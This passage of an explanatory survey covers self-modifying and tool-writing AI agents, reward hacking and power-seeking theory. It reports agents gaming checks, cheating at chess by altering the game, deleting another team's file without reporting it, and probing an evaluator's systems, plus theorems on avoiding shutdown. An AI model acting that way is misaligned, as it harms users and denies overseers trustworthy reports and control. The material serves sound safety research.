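where r′ is the reward for the forced version and r the reward for the ordinary one. A positive difference makes the model more likely to switch next time. Once some ordinary attempts succeed, training compares those with one another instead.

In one test, Countdown, the model had to combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. For example, it could reach −4212 from 2900, 1205, 5911 and 4 with 2900 − 5911 − 1205 + 4. ExpA beat methods that act only through text by 26.3%. In another test, the model had to sort hidden numbers using only "compare" and "swap". It sorted every set of four correctly and discovered a procedure about as efficient as classical sorting algorithms.

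People can inspect ExpA's whole list of actions before training starts, and the model can't add to it. The sorting result shows that a model can still find a new plan with a fixed list. DynaSaur is more useful when people don't know what actions a task will need, but they can't inspect its full list in advance.

### How much self-written tools help newer agents

*Live-SWE-agent* (2025) applies tool-writing to software repair. Its agent may start with only shell commands. At each step, it can run a command or write a script that serves as a new tool, so it can widen its action space to suit the bug it is fixing.

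Many newer agents also save skills, which are written procedures, sometimes with code attached. *SkillsBench* (2026) had three agents write skills for a set of tasks and then attempt the tasks with only those skills. It also tested skills curated for the tasks. The table combines its results with pass rates from *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026), an audit of the benchmark.

| Model | Pass rate without skills | Change with self-written skills | Change with curated skills |
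|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | −11.3 points | +19.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | −8.1 points | +18.2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | −11.5 points | +24.8 points |

These figures come from agents running in each company's own program. They aren't strictly comparable with results from OpenHands, another program for running agents. According to the audit, four of six supposedly skill-free runs in OpenHands still listed 48 built-in skills.

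The agents in the table wrote their skills before attempting the tasks, whereas DynaSaur stores functions it has already run. Learning from finished work seems to work better. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 combinations of an agent and a method for turning its past work into skills. In 15 of them, the agent completed more harmless tasks than it did without learning.

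*Tool-Genesis* (2026) found that even strong models often write faulty tools at the first attempt. Small defects cause larger problems as later steps rely on those tools. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) therefore checks each skill before adding it to the library. If the check fails, the agent reads the error, patches the skill and tries again. This catches skills that don't work, but a working skill can still be unsafe.

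### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Some agents can rewrite the rest of their code as well as their tools. The Gödel machine, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is a program that changes itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. The cutting-stock solver can prove something like this for a new pattern, but nobody can do it for most changes to a language-model agent, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces the proof with a test.

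The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent that has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the records of its own tests, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system tries the new version on ten coding tasks, then on more if it does well. Any version that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent. The underlying language model and the rules for choosing parents stay fixed throughout.

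Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. SWE-bench consists of real bugs in Python projects, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. The table includes results from tests with language models that weren't used in the search.

| Test | Original agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with the same model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
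| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, on the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, on all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, with the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |

The Polyglot results show the optimizer's curse. The winning agent gained 24 points on the tasks used to select it but 16.5 on the full set, nearly a third less. Much of the gain was real, though, since the agent evolved on SWE-bench also doubled the original score on Polyglot, which played no part in its evolution.

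Many of the new features were tools or ways of using them. The original agent could only view or replace whole files, but later versions could view selected lines and replace specific text. The agent also began making several attempts at a task and having a language model pick the best. The archive helped too, since a comparison run that always modified the latest version did worse, and the best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored lower than their parents. A run in which the original agent made all the changes also did worse.

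The test scores can mislead this search, like any other. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that one variant scored well by defeating a check instead of fixing the fault the check was meant to detect.

Later systems change how the search scores agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides the search by the performance of whole lineages, so a mediocre agent with promising descendants can survive. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the subject of the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), agents and their evaluators evolve together. The system's developers call the work preliminary. An evaluator that keeps changing might catch agents' new tricks, but people then have to check the evaluator as well as the agent.

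### How a harmless tool becomes harmful

Whether a tool is safe depends on what it is used for as well as on its code. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to unpack an archive, a single file that contains other files. The agent might write a tool that puts each file wherever the archive specifies. This works well for an archive the user made, so the agent has no reason to check the file names. But an attacker can make an archive in which a file's name directs it to a system folder. If the agent reuses the tool on that archive, the tool may overwrite part of the operating system.

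In another of their examples, an agent wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer records, using a fixed list of details such as names and phone numbers. The agent later used the tool on medical records, where the tool left in ages and postal codes that could help someone identify a patient.

Shao and colleagues call it "misevolution" when an agent's changes to itself cause unintended harm. To measure this in agents that make their own tools, they wrote 25 pairs of tasks, each pair aimed at a different type of security flaw. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a chance to create a tool. The second was similar but sensitive. A language model judged whether the agent's work on the second task was unsafe, and whether the fault was in the tool or in how the agent used it.

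| Model | Unsafe overall | Tool itself unsafe | Sound tool used unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 48% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 36% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 32% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 24% | 32% |

The average was 65.5%. The "over 76%" in the paper's introduction, which other papers have repeated, is the worst model's result. The best and worst models differed by only five of the 25 cases, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also the judge. Since every case targeted a known flaw, the rate in ordinary work is probably much lower. The 65.5% also doesn't measure how much harm reuse adds, because the same models might have written unsafe code for the second task without a stored tool.

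In nearly half of the unsafe cases (last column), the tool was sound, so reviewing it before storage would have found nothing wrong.

### Why approving the original list is not enough

Suppose a company approves two tools for its agent, one that reads customer files and one that sends messages. The agent then writes a third that reads a file, summarizes it and sends the summary to a given address. Both approved tools are acceptable for their usual purposes, but the new one can send private data outside the company in a single step. If the agent names it "send summary", someone who later sees that name in a record may not realize that the tool reads customer files.

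If the original list includes a general tool such as a Python interpreter, approving the list lets the agent do almost anything the computer allows. Writing a new tool then makes one use of that access easier to repeat, but doesn't give the agent any new access.

Storage also makes mistakes last longer. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that harm to a fixed agent ends with the session, while an agent that stores an unsafe tool can carry it into every later task. Mao and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to write a script that automatically sends private settings files to a team address, and save it as the standard setup. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard setup, and the agent sends their private settings to the same outside address.

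To test how often this happens, Mao and colleagues gave agents 18 tasks, half of them malicious, followed by three harmless ones in a new session. Only the skill library carried over. Agents wrote unsafe skills in all 21 combinations of agent and learning method, and caused harm in the new session in 15 of them. When harmless tasks replaced the malicious ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. In a separate test of two combinations, however, the rate was 16% without any malicious tasks, so skills learned from harmless tasks may not always be that safe.

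Harmless experience can also make an agent more willing to carry out harmful requests. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, studied agents that store written lessons from past tasks rather than code. After learning only from harmless tasks, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 23% of the harmful requests in a web-browsing test, up from 17%. With GPT-4o, the rate rose from 37% to 50%. The rate rose for all seven models tested, on all three benchmarks.

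Adding ordinary instructions of the same length instead of the lessons had little effect in most cases, so the main cause was the lessons' content. Zhao and colleagues conclude that records of completed tasks teach an agent how to proceed but not when to stop. In a household test, for example, a lesson about lighting something can be harmless in one task and dangerous in another. Retrieving more lessons at a time made the agents less safe, even though each lesson was harmless on its own.

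### What the safeguards cost

Shao and colleagues suggest scanning each new tool before storage and having a language model check it again before reuse. They didn't test this, but Mao and colleagues tested a similar method, SafeEvolve, on skills. When an agent writes a skill, one model looks for unsafe steps and another deletes or narrows them. SafeEvolve then tracks what happens when the agent uses the skill and retires it if the evidence of harm becomes strong enough. A gentler version, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repair only if the skill still works on a few harmless tasks, and suspends doubtful skills before retiring them.

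The table shows results for OpenClaw agents in the new session, combining two learning methods. Each row covers 150 runs of harmless tasks.

| Safeguard | Runs with harm | Runs that completed the task | Runs that retrieved an unsafe skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% | 35.3% |
| Managing skills by usefulness alone | 8.0% | 72.0% | 30.7% |
| ClawKeeper (safety skills, plugins and a separate monitor) | 7.3% | 59.3% | 25.3% |
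| SecureClaw (rule-based security checks) | 4.7% | 60.0% | 24.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% | 11.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% | 8.7% |

Managing skills by usefulness alone prevented most of the harm and raised the completion rate, so the first improvements in safety needn't reduce the number of tasks completed. SafeEvolve had the lowest rate of harm, but SecureClaw had only one more harmful run out of 150 and completed 29 more tasks, which makes it the better choice on these figures. SafeEvolve's main advantage is that its agents retrieved far fewer unsafe skills, which could matter more if the agents later ran without SecureClaw's rules.

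Most of the drop in task completion under SafeEvolve came from retiring skills. When Mao and colleagues turned that feature off, the completion rate rose from 40.7% to 60.7%, while the rate of harm rose from 4.0% to 5.3%, which amounts to two more harmful runs. None of the safeguards did much to stop agents from carrying out the malicious tasks in the first place. Agents completed between 66% and 70% of those tasks with or without them.

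Tools that agents build from outside code need a separate check. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.3% of the time. An instruction to assess safety first raised this to 69.0%, but nearly a third of the malicious projects still got through. A fuller test would also count the harmless projects that the warned agent rejects, since Zhao and colleagues found that giving agents examples of refusals made them safer but also led them to refuse harmless tasks.

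Permissions can limit the damage a faulty tool does, even when nobody has noticed the fault. If the archive tool can write only to one folder, a malicious archive can't use it to overwrite a system file elsewhere. *SkillHarness* (2026) attaches conditions to each skill, such as checking that the user has consented before the agent submits data. It stores these conditions only if someone has defined a safety policy, so people still have to decide which actions need safeguards.

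Isolating an agent limits the damage that any of its tools can do. Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine in a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer, with time limits and restricted network access. Nguyen and colleagues advise against using DynaSaur in the real world in its current form. Every run of the Darwin Gödel Machine used the sandbox, so its results don't show how much isolation reduces performance. The reduction is probably small for repairing software, where the agent can work on a copy of the code. It would be much larger for an agent that has to send email or buy things, because cutting off the network blocks useful messages and purchases along with harmful ones.

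## Reward hacking when an agent has more actions to choose from

A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do outside it, but the agent can still score well inside it without doing what people wanted. This kind of reward hacking requires a proxy objective that scores some action too highly and an agent that can find that action. Giving an agent more actions can therefore cause reward hacking even if the proxy stays the same.

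Suppose a program controls the traffic light on a highway on-ramp. The city wants short journeys, but speed is easier to measure, so the program maximizes the average speed of cars on the highway. It chooses from ten light settings that engineers have used for years. The worst gives an average speed of 60 km/h and an average journey of 30 minutes. Each better setting adds 1 km/h and saves a minute, so the best gives 69 km/h and 21 minutes. With these ten settings, the program chooses the same one it would if it minimized journey time.

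Someone then adds an eleventh setting, which keeps the light red all day. Highway traffic speeds up to 75 km/h, but drivers at the ramp have to make a long detour, and the average journey takes 40 minutes. The program picks this setting, the worst of the eleven. Yet speed is still usually a good guide to journey time, since the faster setting gives shorter journeys in 45 of the 55 pairs of settings.

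This differs from the optimizer's curse, where the errors are random and measuring again corrects them. Measuring again wouldn't help here, because the city could test the eleventh setting a hundred times and get 75 km/h every time. A flawed proxy can also make a longer list of options harmful, whereas a longer list usually still helps when the errors are random.

### Nine flawed proxies in four simulations

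In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested whether more capable agents exploit a flawed proxy more. They trained agents on nine proxies in four simulations, then measured how well the agents did on the true objective. The table gives one proxy from each simulation.

| Simulation | True objective | Proxy | What more capable agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway traffic | Short commutes, gentle acceleration | Average speed in place of commute time | Stopped cars from merging |
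| Epidemic policy | Low health, economic and political costs | The same without political costs | Imposed restrictions earlier |
| Insulin doses | Low cost of treatment | Low health risk | Gave more insulin |
| The video game Riverraid | Game score | Surviving while shooting as little as possible | Survived longer and scored more |

In their main experiments, Pan and colleagues varied the size of the agent's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. A larger network chooses from the same moves at each step but can learn more complicated strategies, so it has a wider set of plans. As the networks grew, results on the true objective got worse for five of the nine proxies, and the decline was sudden for four of those five.

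Small networks learned to merge a car into the highway traffic while slowing the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. Most cars were already on the highway, so the average speed rose, but the average commute got longer because the stopped car made no progress. Pan and colleagues call a sudden change like this a phase transition. Someone who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of it.

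The other cases are less clearly failures. The larger epidemic agents kept both intensive-care use and restrictions low on average. Their policy counts as worse only because the true objective includes the political damage from imposing rules before people see many infections. The larger insulin agents reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. Many patients would still prefer that treatment if they could afford it.

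Pan and colleagues also varied the action space while keeping the network the same size. They rounded the traffic agent's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. If accelerations ran from −3 to 3 m/s², for example, a step of 1 would allow seven choices and a step of 0.1 would allow 61. As the step got smaller, the proxy score stayed roughly the same but the true result got worse.

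The ramp case differs slightly, because the new setting there scored higher than the old ones. One explanation is that finer control gave the agent more ways to reach the same score, and nothing in its training favored the harmless ones. The experiment covered one simulation and one network size, so it is only suggestive.

The proxies were not obviously bad, since in most cases they rose and fell with the true objective, as in the 45 pairs of light settings. Automatic detection of bad agents was also unreliable. Pan and colleagues tried three methods that compared an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent. One method ranked a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one 89% of the time in one traffic task, but only 45% of the time, worse than chance, in the epidemic simulation.

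### A robot with up to 75 candidate actions

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of actions more directly. In its experiment, a model that controls a simulated robot proposes between 1 and 75 short sequences of movements. A verifier predicts where each would lead over the next five steps and scores it for progress and safety. The robot carries out the highest-scoring sequence, then repeats the process.

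Khattar and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into the verifier. One version's predictions of object positions were typically off by about 10 cm along each axis. Of two other versions, one overestimated how strongly the robot's arm responded and the other underestimated it. The table shows averages over 60 tasks, such as placing an apple on a plate without touching a person's hand.

| Choice of action | Completed safely | Broke a safety rule |
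|---|---|---|
| Only one candidate | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, flawed verifier | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Best of 75, accurate verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |

A longer list still helped on average, even with a flawed verifier. But the verifier's errors eliminated about half of the possible gain in safe completions and four-fifths of the possible reduction in safety violations.

Some tasks went worse with more candidates. When the robot had to hand over a soda, safe completions fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75. But Khattar and colleagues chose this example because it showed the effect strongly, and each figure comes from only ten runs, so chance could explain much of the fall.

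Better evidence comes from a test in which the researchers replayed the same situations with different numbers of candidates. They first discarded every candidate that the verifier predicted would be unsafe. Even so, the robot's choice was unsafe in 95 situations when it had five candidates and in 161 when it had 75. Part of this increase may come from situations where none of the first five candidates looked safe, which were left out of the five-candidate count. But the filter can't remove an unsafe action that the verifier wrongly predicts to be safe, and a longer list is more likely to contain one that also scores well.

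Later theory also suggests that Pan and colleagues found one possible pattern rather than a general rule. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), as a program selects more strongly for a proxy, true quality can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or keep falling. Measuring only the proxy doesn't reveal which of these is happening.

### From simulated cars to language-model agents

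Language-model agents often have many more actions to choose from than a simulated car, because they can run almost any command on a computer. In February 2025, TIME reported on experiments in which Palisade Research asked seven AI models to win at chess against a strong chess program. Some models tried to alter the game itself instead of playing better moves.

Xataka On's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* reports that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games and DeepSeek R1 in 11%. o1-preview won 6% of its games by cheating. No other model broke the rules without being prompted to.

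Xataka On reports that the biologist Carl Bergstrom objected to calling this cheating, which he described as "anthropomorphizing wildly", because the model solved the task with the moves available to it. That is a good objection to claims about the model's motives, but the practical problem remains. Someone who asks for a win at chess normally assumes the model will play chess, and these models could take actions that violated that assumption.

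Training can make such shortcuts more common. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight tests in which a model could score well by doing something its users didn't want. In one, the model had to complete several written tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. The evaluator checked only that every task had an answer in the right format, so a model could score well by making up an answer for the empty one.

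They compared four pairs of models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the trained version exploited flaws more often, with a relative increase of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% on coding tests and 43% on the others. Some of this may reflect ability rather than inclination, since the models without this training sometimes couldn't get far enough into a task to exploit it. Giving a model more time to reason had a weaker effect, which varied between tests.

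When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models the additional option of abandoning a task they couldn't complete, the models exploited flaws much less often, though they didn't stop entirely. A model that can only submit an answer has to make one up when the question is missing, so letting it report the problem gives it an honest alternative.

An action can also be available for a long time before an agent considers it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, even though the cheat had been possible all along.

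Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. Agents that saw an accepted cheat may have inferred that cheating was allowed, but that can't be the whole explanation. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If a company catches one agent cheating and leaves the example in a shared record, other agents may still copy it.

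### Whether more capable models cheat more

Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It reports the average share of runs with cheating for 20 models across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example, in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

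| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the strongest publicly available models, so more capable models don't necessarily cheat more. The large differences between models on the same benchmark suggest that training matters a great deal. Google's newer models also cheated less than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

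These models could still cheat often elsewhere, despite the low figures. An average of 0.8% could mean that a model cheats in one run out of five in a single scenario and never in the other 24. A more capable model may also cheat less because it can solve the tasks honestly. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks that gave them opportunities to skip checks or tamper with the scoring. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only while the model can still find an honest solution.

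*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews several other comparisons, which don't show a consistent trend. A report by the coding company Cursor found that more capable models generally cheat more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench*, a set of coding tests, showed the same trend except for Claude models. On *SpecBench*, which uses longer coding projects, more capable models generally cheated less.

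*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that every model tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time, with no clear trend by capability. The institute used another language model to look for cheating and treats its figures as lower bounds. If more capable models hide their cheating better, actual attempts could rise with capability even though detected attempts show no clear trend.

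A more capable agent can do more damage by cheating, even if it cheats no more often than a weaker one. In one of AISI's tests, a setup error had made the task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. A weaker model might have been just as likely to look for a shortcut but unable to find that one.

Removing bad options can work well. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes that closed off shortcuts cut the rate of cheating by 88%, from about 6.5% to 0.8%, without lowering the success rate. But developers can only close off the shortcuts they know about. Rogero describes how developers of the Qwen models blocked agents from using certain commands to reach the code-sharing site GitHub, and the agents tried other commands instead.

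Telling a model not to cheat is less dependable. In a 2025 test by the evaluation group METR, which Rogero also reproduces, a model exploited the scoring 80% of the time, whether or not the instructions included "Please do not cheat." More specific instructions greatly reduced cheating in the tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, but didn't eliminate it.

### Staying near familiar actions

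A planner can also avoid strange actions without a list of bad ones. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method for this called the quantilizer. It uses a proxy objective and a trusted distribution, which gives the probability that a source people already consider acceptable, such as a careful human operator, would take each action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q of the trusted distribution, and picks from that fraction at random.

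In the highway example, suppose engineers choose the ten familiar settings about equally often and keep the light red all day once in 10,000 times. A program that maximizes speed always picks the red light. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps the top tenth of the engineers' choices, which includes the red light and nearly all uses of the best familiar setting. It picks the red light 0.1% of the time and the best familiar setting the rest of the time.

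The red light is ten times as likely as it was with the engineers, and no action can become more likely by a larger factor than that. If D(a) is the probability of action a in the trusted distribution and Q(a) is its probability under the quantilizer, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Multiplying both sides by the harm each action does and adding up over all the actions gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm of the trusted distribution) / q.

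This holds whichever actions are harmful, so nobody needs to identify them. Suppose the trusted operator causes a disaster once in a million decisions, and q is 0.01. The quantilizer then causes a disaster at most once in 10,000 decisions, even if the proxy gives the disastrous actions the highest scores. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement of Taylor's work, adds that no other strategy that keeps expected harm this low scores higher on the proxy.

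Limiting the number of candidates has a similar effect. A program that takes the best of N random proposals can pick an action only if the action is among them, and the chance of that is at most N times its probability in a single proposal. Taking the best of 100 therefore has the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. By the same reasoning, Khattar and colleagues' robot could be at most 75 times as likely to choose a given action at any one step as it would be with a single proposal.

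Khattar and colleagues also tried choosing randomly among the 75 candidates, favoring those with higher scores. When the verifier underestimated how strongly the arm responded, safe completions rose from 48.7% to 53.0% and safety violations fell from 7.8% to 5.2%. The gain was smaller with errors in the objects' positions, and no single setting was best throughout. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a related idea to language models by lowering the scores of answers unlike the model's typical ones.

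### What the quantilizer gives up

The most obvious drawback of a quantilizer is lower performance. If scores are normally distributed, a random pick from the top 1% of actions averages about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a million actions averages about 4.9. When the proxy is accurate, the quantilizer loses that difference and gains no safety in return.

It also can't choose an action that has zero probability in the trusted distribution, such as using a tool that an agent has just invented. People could add this action to the distribution and assign it a probability, but they would then have to guess how much harm the tool might do.

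The bound is useless if the trusted source is too dangerous or q is too small. If an operator causes a disaster in 1% of decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause one every time. Even an acceptable risk per decision adds up over many decisions. A quantilizer that causes one disaster per 10,000 decisions on average has about a 63% chance of causing at least one in 10,000 decisions, compared with about 1% for the trusted operator. An agent that makes a decision every minute would make that many in about a week. People could instead apply the method once to a whole plan, but this requires a trusted distribution of whole plans, which is harder to obtain.

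The guarantee also depends on what the proxy leaves out. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee holds when the omitted effects are harms, or when their benefits have a known limit. Suppose instead that half of an operator's actions have a hidden benefit of 10 and the other half a hidden harm of 10. The operator looks harmless on average, but the actions with the highest proxy scores could all come from the harmful half. If hidden benefits and harms can both be unlimited, the only policy with a guarantee is an exact copy of the trusted distribution.

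Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games with human demonstrations. In one, a simulated one-legged robot had to move forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent learned to fall over. The abstract reports that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", but the detailed results are more mixed. Quantilizers beat the ordinary agent on the true objective in all three games. They did clearly better than imitating all the demonstrations only in the robot game, and only with q = 0.01. In the other two games, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

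One of those two was a pinball game, the only one of the three where the guarantee applied. A likely reason is that the program learned from a limited number of demonstrations and could only approximate the top fraction. The formula assumes that the planner knows the trusted distribution exactly, including how often people do very rare and harmful things, and the planner can't learn that from a few hundred recorded games.

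## Power-seeking and the number of options an agent keeps open

A quantilizer limits how often an agent takes unusual actions of any kind. Some actions, such as obtaining a password, earning money or preventing people from switching the agent off, deserve particular attention because they let it do more later. These actions can help with almost any goal, so an agent might take them even if nobody rewarded it for doing so.

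Suppose a robot comes to a fork. The left path leads to a dock, where the robot switches off for good. The right path leads to a kitchen, a workshop and a garden, and the robot can stay in any one of them. Its reward depends only on where it ends up. If the rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each of the four places is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the right path is best three times in four. Adding a fourth place on the right raises this to four in five.

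Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed a general theory of such cases. They model the world as a set of states, with actions that move the agent from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The power of a state s is

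power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the total discounted reward from s onward under the optimal policy for one reward function, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E averages over many reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because an agent already in s can't affect that reward. The first factor converts the total into an average per step.

Suppose every reward between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A robot in the dock can only stay there, so its power is the average reward of a single place, 0.5. A robot in a hallway one step from the kitchen, workshop and garden can go to whichever is best, and the best of three rewards averages 0.75. With four places, its power would be 0.8. In this theory, an action is power-seeking if it leads to a state with more power than an alternative would. The agent doesn't have to value power or have any concept of it.

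### Why most goals favor the larger set

Designers don't draw rewards at random, and Turner and colleagues' main argument doesn't assume that they do. Some reward functions make the dock best, such as 10 for the dock, 5 for the kitchen, 3 for the workshop and 0 for the garden. For any such function, swapping the dock's reward with that of the kitchen, the workshop or the garden makes the right path best. Of the 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four places, six give the 10 to the dock and 18 give it to a place on the right.

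The theorems define "most reward functions" by taking a reward function and shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way. For any reward function, at least as many of the resulting versions favor the larger set of options as favor the smaller one.

The larger set must contain a copy of the smaller one. If the agent discounts later rewards, every course available on the left must match one on the right, with the same timing, under some relabeling of the states. Otherwise an impatient robot might go left because the dock is closer. If the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited time, only the places where it can end up have to match.

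Turner and colleagues apply this second result to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player. Running into a nearby ghost immediately ends the game in one final state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes within reach. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring. By the same argument, if being switched off is a single final state, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to avoid shutdown.

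However, the action that gives an agent more power may not be the best one for most goals. Power measures how well the agent could do on average across goals, while counting the goals for which an action is better ignores how much better it is. Turner and colleagues give an example in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

### Agents that don't maximize reward

Real agents are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the argument to any decision-making process that is retargetable, meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. The settings could be a reward function or something else that affects the choice.

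Suppose that for every setting that sends an agent to the smaller set, there are n changes that would send it to the larger set instead, and no two of these changes ever produce the same setting. Then at least n times as many settings send the agent to the larger set as to the smaller one. At the fork, the dock can swap rewards with three other places, so n is 3, which matches the 18 to 6 split. The earlier theorem showed only that at least as many settings send the agent to the larger set as to the smaller one.

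The agent needn't have goals. Turner and Tadepalli describe a player whose setting is a number from 1 to 6. It runs into the ghost if the number is 1 and avoids it otherwise, so five of the six settings keep it alive. A player that picks a final state at random also meets the definition, because it usually picks one from the larger set. A player that always runs into the ghost does not meet it, because no setting changes its choice.

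The extension applies broadly because it requires few assumptions, and for the same reason it doesn't show that agents want power in any ordinary sense. In applying it to AI, Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, since a useful method can train an agent for many different tasks.

### What counting goals leaves out

The theorems count possible goals but don't account for how likely each one is. If engineers train the robot to return to its dock every evening, its actual reward function may be one of the six that favor the dock, in which case the other 18 don't matter. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but reply that it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

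Turner and Tadepalli add that a trained agent may not try to maximize its reward in new situations. The original paper conjectures but does not prove that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory to ask what a superintelligent agent would do if its desires were random. Gallow finds that it would be biased towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose the agent is offered ten prizes, one per day, and can take only one. If each prize is equally likely to be the one it wants most, it will wait on the first day nine times out of ten.

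But a bias towards more choices can work against survival. In another of Gallow's examples, the agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it chooses again. With up to three rounds, there are four plans: take the safe option at once, after one round, after two, or never. Three of the four begin with a round of roulette, so an agent equally likely to follow any plan would probably start by risking its life.

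Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because of the time it takes and the risk of failure. An agent whose only goal is to deliver milk as soon as possible would waste time by gathering resources first.

Agents may still seek resources that are easy to get and open up many options. If the robot at the fork needed a key to enter the kitchen, workshop or garden, picking up the key would be best for three goals in four, provided it took almost no effort. If getting the key took all day, far fewer goals would justify the effort. Whether most goals favor seeking a resource therefore depends on facts about the environment, which can't be inferred from the assumption that goals are random.

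Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even a real tendency to seek power would not be enough to show a catastrophic risk. Most people would find more money useful and many try to earn more, but few would rob a bank, because they also care about other people and the law. To show that AI threatens humanity, one would have to show that agents are likely to pursue power so far that they permanently disempower everyone else. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar comparison with countries, which may seek power without trying to destroy every competitor.

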